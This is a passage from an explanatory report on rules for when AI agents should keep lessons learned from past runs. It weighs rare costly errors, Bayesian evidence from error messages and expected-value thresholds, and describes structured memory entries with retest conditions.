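Strict admission rules also have drawbacks, which are greatest when a lesson would prevent a rare disaster. Suppose an agent deletes the wrong file in one run out of 100, and checking the file name first would reduce this to one in 1,000. Demonstrating the benefit would take more than 1,000 runs with the check and more than 1,000 without it, and about ten files would be lost in the runs without it. Nobody would run that experiment with files that mattered. Under Foster and Kokko's inequality, it is sensible to adopt the check on weak evidence because checking takes little effort and deleting the wrong file can do serious harm.

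Many lessons also go out of date before a long test can finish. A website may change its layout several times in the 19 months that 580 nightly exports would take. If tool A breaks down for ten nights, the lesson "use tool B for now" is useful on the second night, but tool A will be working again long before hundreds of episodes could confirm the lesson.

One episode can also be enough when the environment explains what happened. Bayes' rule gives the odds that an explanation is true after new evidence:

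$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{explanation true})}{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{explanation false})}$$

Suppose an expired login causes one in 20 of a site's rejections, so the odds start at 1 to 19. The message "session expired" appears with 95% of those rejections and only 0.1% of others. The fraction is then 950, and seeing the message once raises the probability of an expired login from 5% to 98%. In the earlier comparison between a lesson that raises success to 80% and one that does nothing, each success multiplied the odds by only 1.14, so it would take more than 50 successes in a row to move the odds as far as that one message does.

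If an agent had to confirm every lesson five times before keeping it, it would fail on an expired login again before it could use what it had already read in the error message. But that message supports only a narrow lesson, such as "log in again when this site reports an expired session", and not a broad one like "log in again before every form".

### Choosing between a missed lesson and a false one

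No admission rule can avoid both kinds of error, so the standard should depend on what each error costs. Let $q$ be the probability that a lesson is sound, $G$ the gain from following it if it is, and $L$ the loss from following it if it isn't. Following it pays on average when

$$qG > (1-q)L \quad\text{or}\quad q > \frac{L}{G+L}$$

If a lesson would add ten successes per 100 episodes when sound and lose 25 when false, keeping it improves the expected result only if the probability that it is sound is above about 71%. If a false lesson would lose only one success per 100 episodes, the threshold drops to about 9%.

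The formula leaves out how easily an agent can correct each error. An agent that misses a useful lesson will often get another chance to learn it, but one that mistakenly bans a good tool stops using it and so never sees evidence that the ban is wrong, which is the hot stove effect. Lessons against an action should therefore require stronger confirmation than lessons that add a harmless step, or the agent should at least be made to try the action again later.

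A harness doesn't have to choose between believing a lesson and deleting it. It can store the lesson with the evidence behind it and the conditions under which it applies, and change both as results arrive. For the failed export, such an entry might look like this:

| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Observation | Tool A failed on 3 March with a dropped connection |
| Record so far | Tool A succeeded in 170 of 201 runs, tool B in 120 of 200 |
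| Applies to | The nightly sales export |
| Advice | Keep using tool A, but switch to tool B if tool A fails three nights running |
| Retest | After a switch, try tool A again within a week |
| Source | The full trajectory of 3 March |

Thomas similarly advises people who use an assistant on a long project to separate confirmed decisions from assumptions, date anything that changes, and keep the document that justifies each rule. Commercial products already support some of these practices. Business Standard reports that Microsoft's procedural memory turns past runs into procedures that state when an approach applies. Mint reports that Anthropic's dreaming feature writes its changes to a separate store, so a developer can discard a bad revision and keep the original. Ding and colleagues call this kind of rollback the rarest capability in the systems they surveyed.

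Writing the conditions down is not enough if the reader overlooks them, as Qwen 3.8 Max did with its lesson about backups. A program can enforce conditions like those in the export entry by counting tool A's failures, adding the advice to switch only after the third in a row, and removing it when a test call succeeds. Conditions such as "when the task resembles this one" still need a model's judgement, and withholding is the more practical check on those.
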